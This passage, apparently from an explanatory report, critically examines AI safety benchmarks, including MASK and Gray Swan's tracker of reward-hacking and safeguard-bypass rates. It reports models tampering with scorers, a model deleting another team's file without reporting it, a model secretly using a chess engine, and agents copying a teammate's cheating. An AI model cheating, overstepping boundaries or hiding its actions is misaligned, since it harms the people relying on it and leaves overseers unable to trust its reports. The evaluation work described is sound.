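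A more basic objection is that a property can improve with general ability and still matter for safety. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, people who rely on them are better off. Ren and colleagues accept that such a property will probably improve as models become more capable, and argue that safety researchers should then work on something else. So a rising TruthfulQA score can be fair evidence that models have become more truthful, but it is poor evidence that safety research caused the improvement or that overall risk has fallen. Ren and colleagues also note that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good, since random scores would also have one. Their conclusion that alignment theory is counterproductive goes well beyond what these correlations can show.

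In 2025, some of the same researchers published MASK, a benchmark designed to separate honesty from knowledge. It uses neutral questions to establish what a model believes, then pressures the model to say something else, and counts a lie if the second answer contradicts the first. Larger models were more knowledgeable but not more honest. More recently, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) tries to make conduct easier to score by planting detectable shortcuts in coding tasks, so that a program can detect cheating without relying on the judgement of people or another AI.

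### Comparing developers with the Frontier Hazard Tracker

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public comparison of models on 17 safety benchmarks of its own. One measures reward hacking, or cheating to complete a task. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that this benchmark uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the model should have respected. In one case, a model that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

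Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the average share of runs in which a model cheated and how often a single attempt to bypass a model's safeguards succeeds. The 62.8% in the last row comes from Faisal.

| Model | Cheating | Chemical safeguards broken | Biological safeguards broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |
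| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | – | – |

The cheating rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so one scenario can move it by up to 4 points. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% could mean that it always cheats in two scenarios and never in the other 23. In that case, if we treat the scenarios as a random sample of similar tasks, the standard error would be about 5.4 points, and the gap between Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra could be due to which scenarios Gray Swan happened to write. The gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be explained that way.

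The table is evidence that these OpenAI models cheat less than these Google models on tasks of this kind. It is less helpful for ranking the two companies, because the cheating rates of Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. The rate for the specific model a customer plans to use is more useful to her.

The wording of the tasks also matters. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated a test in which a model called Astra had to play chess to show "your ability". Astra used a chess program in all 20 games without disclosing it. After Hoang added a definition saying that the moves must come from the model's own thinking, Astra used the program in none of five games. The model may have honestly misread the original instruction, although its failure to disclose the program counts somewhat against that. The definition may also have alerted it to what Hoang was testing.

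A low cheating rate could also reflect ability, the confusion Ren and colleagues warned about. A strong model has less reason to cheat on a task it can finish honestly. If that is why GPT-6.2 Astra cheats so rarely, it might cheat more on harder tasks. Gray Swan could test this by comparing each model's cheating rates on tasks it can and can't solve.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) takes its title from the claim that such cheating signals worse trouble where the stakes are higher. This is plausible, but ordinary tasks can't establish it, and models might be more careful when more is at stake. There is stronger evidence that cheating rates measured on one model at a time don't carry over to groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 AI agents, in which agents that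 rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% also cheated.

A low rate per task can also mean a high risk over many tasks. If a model cheats on 0.8% of tasks, the chance that it cheats at least once in 100 independent tasks is 55% (1 − 0.992^100). The same applies to attackers, who can try repeatedly. If attempts to break the chemical safeguards succeeded independently, 20 attempts would have a 25% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's and a 69% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon's. Real attempts are not independent, since a request that fails once may fail every time, but a customer worried about determined attackers still needs the success rate over many attempts.

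Like Cognition, Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so outsiders can't check the grading. It also has a commercial interest. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises pre-release testing to the kind of company the tracker ranks. Gray Swan publishes an independence policy, but even without favouritism, a developer that buys such testing may get useful practice on similar problems.

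Another auditor could check the ranking with different scenarios, and should also vary the set-up. Anzen Research, a small independent auditor, tested Kimi K3 once with reasoning and the provider's filter on, and once with neither. The results differed so much that Anzen advised against basing policy on any single score. Whoever runs an open-weight model decides whether to use a filter.
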